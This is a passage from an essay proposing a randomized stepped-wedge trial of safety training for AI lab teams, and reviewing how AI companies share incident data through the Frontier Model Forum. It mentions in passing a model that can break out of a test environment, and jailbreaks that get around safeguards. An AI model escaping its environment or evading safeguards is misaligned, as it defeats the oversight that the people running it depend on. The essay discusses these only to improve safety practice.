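Logs contain only what somebody thought to record. If staff expect managers to use logs against them, they may also move quick tests to a machine without logging. Publishing results by team instead of by person would reduce that temptation.

### A trial that AI teams could run

Teams could start the training at different times, in random order, so that none has had it at the beginning of the study and all have had it by the end. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes this approach as particularly suitable when an intervention will probably do more good than harm, or when it can't be delivered everywhere at once. Both conditions apply to a safety course with one or two instructors.

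*The effect of training doctors in communication skills on women's satisfaction* reports a trial that tested staff training this way. Hospitals in Damascus introduced a communication course for doctors at four different times, two months apart, and a statistician who saw only coded names drew the order at random. Twelve AI teams from several organisations could follow the same timetable.

| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
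|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three teams | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Next three | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Next three | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| Last three | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

Every two months, each team would check five practice environments. Four would contain five seeded faults each, and one would contain none. Each environment would take half a day to check, so each team would spend about 12 working days on these checks over the whole trial, plus the time for the course.

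If untrained teams find 50% of the faults and trained teams find 65%, the standard calculation for this design gives the trial roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The chance is somewhat lower if a team's scores vary between periods for other reasons. Trained teams would be missing 30% fewer faults, and detecting a 30% drop in exposures in Canada would take over four years.

The people who plant the faults and mark the answers should not know which teams have taken the course. Untrained teams should get no feedback on their scores until they take it, because feedback would also train them. Teams that share an office should start together, since they would otherwise pass on the lessons and perhaps the answers. The exercises should be as harmless as Ruth's, and anyone who notices a real hazard should report it at once, even if doing so affects the data.

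AI models would change during those ten months, but trained and untrained teams would face the same changes at the same time. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that the design can also show whether an effect changes over time. The first three teams would keep taking tests for up to eight months after their course started, long enough to see some forgetting.

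A smaller trial is possible, but chance could more easily explain its result. *The efficacy of Protected Mealtimes in hospitalised patients* describes a trial with three wards that took only four weeks. Three teams can take the course in only six orders, so even if the course had no effect, a random draw would pick the order that makes it look most effective one time in six.

Finding planted faults is only a stand-in for preventing accidents, so the trial should also use logs to check whether teams with better scores have fewer near misses in their real work. If scores rise but near misses don't fall, the exercises are probably testing the wrong faults.

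### Where shared data could come from

No company has enough teams to run this trial comfortably by itself, and the existing scheme for sharing safety information between AI companies covers the wrong subjects. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, set up the scheme through a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

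None of these categories covers staff error. A company could presumably share that its model can break out of a test environment, because that is a dangerous capability. But it would have no obvious place to report that two companies had each failed to check the connection, which is what a trainer would want to know.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the companies share. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how the agreement is used are unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but doesn't give the number of incidents. The forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies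 too.

The forum thinks near misses belong in voluntary channels like its own. It argues that companies will share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report or lead to a penalty, and that very broad reporting laws can make serious cases hard to find among minor ones. Its members have an interest in lighter regulation, but the argument fits trainers' need to hear about mistakes at other laboratories. A mandatory report usually goes only from the company to the regulator.

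A second scheme may follow. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its model is FINRA, the US financial industry's self-regulator, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The plans include rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the report. It also quotes a sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern.

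Either organisation could collect the data a trial needs without asking for anything commercially sensitive. Each team would submit its number of runs, the near misses found in its logs and reported by its staff, as separate counts, and its scores on seeded faults. An independent statistician could remove the company names before anyone else saw the figures. The members would have to agree on what counts as a run and a near miss before they started, and keep those definitions throughout, because a change partway through could distort the results. Canada's unexplained jump in 2018, for example, came in the same year that its reporting form changed.
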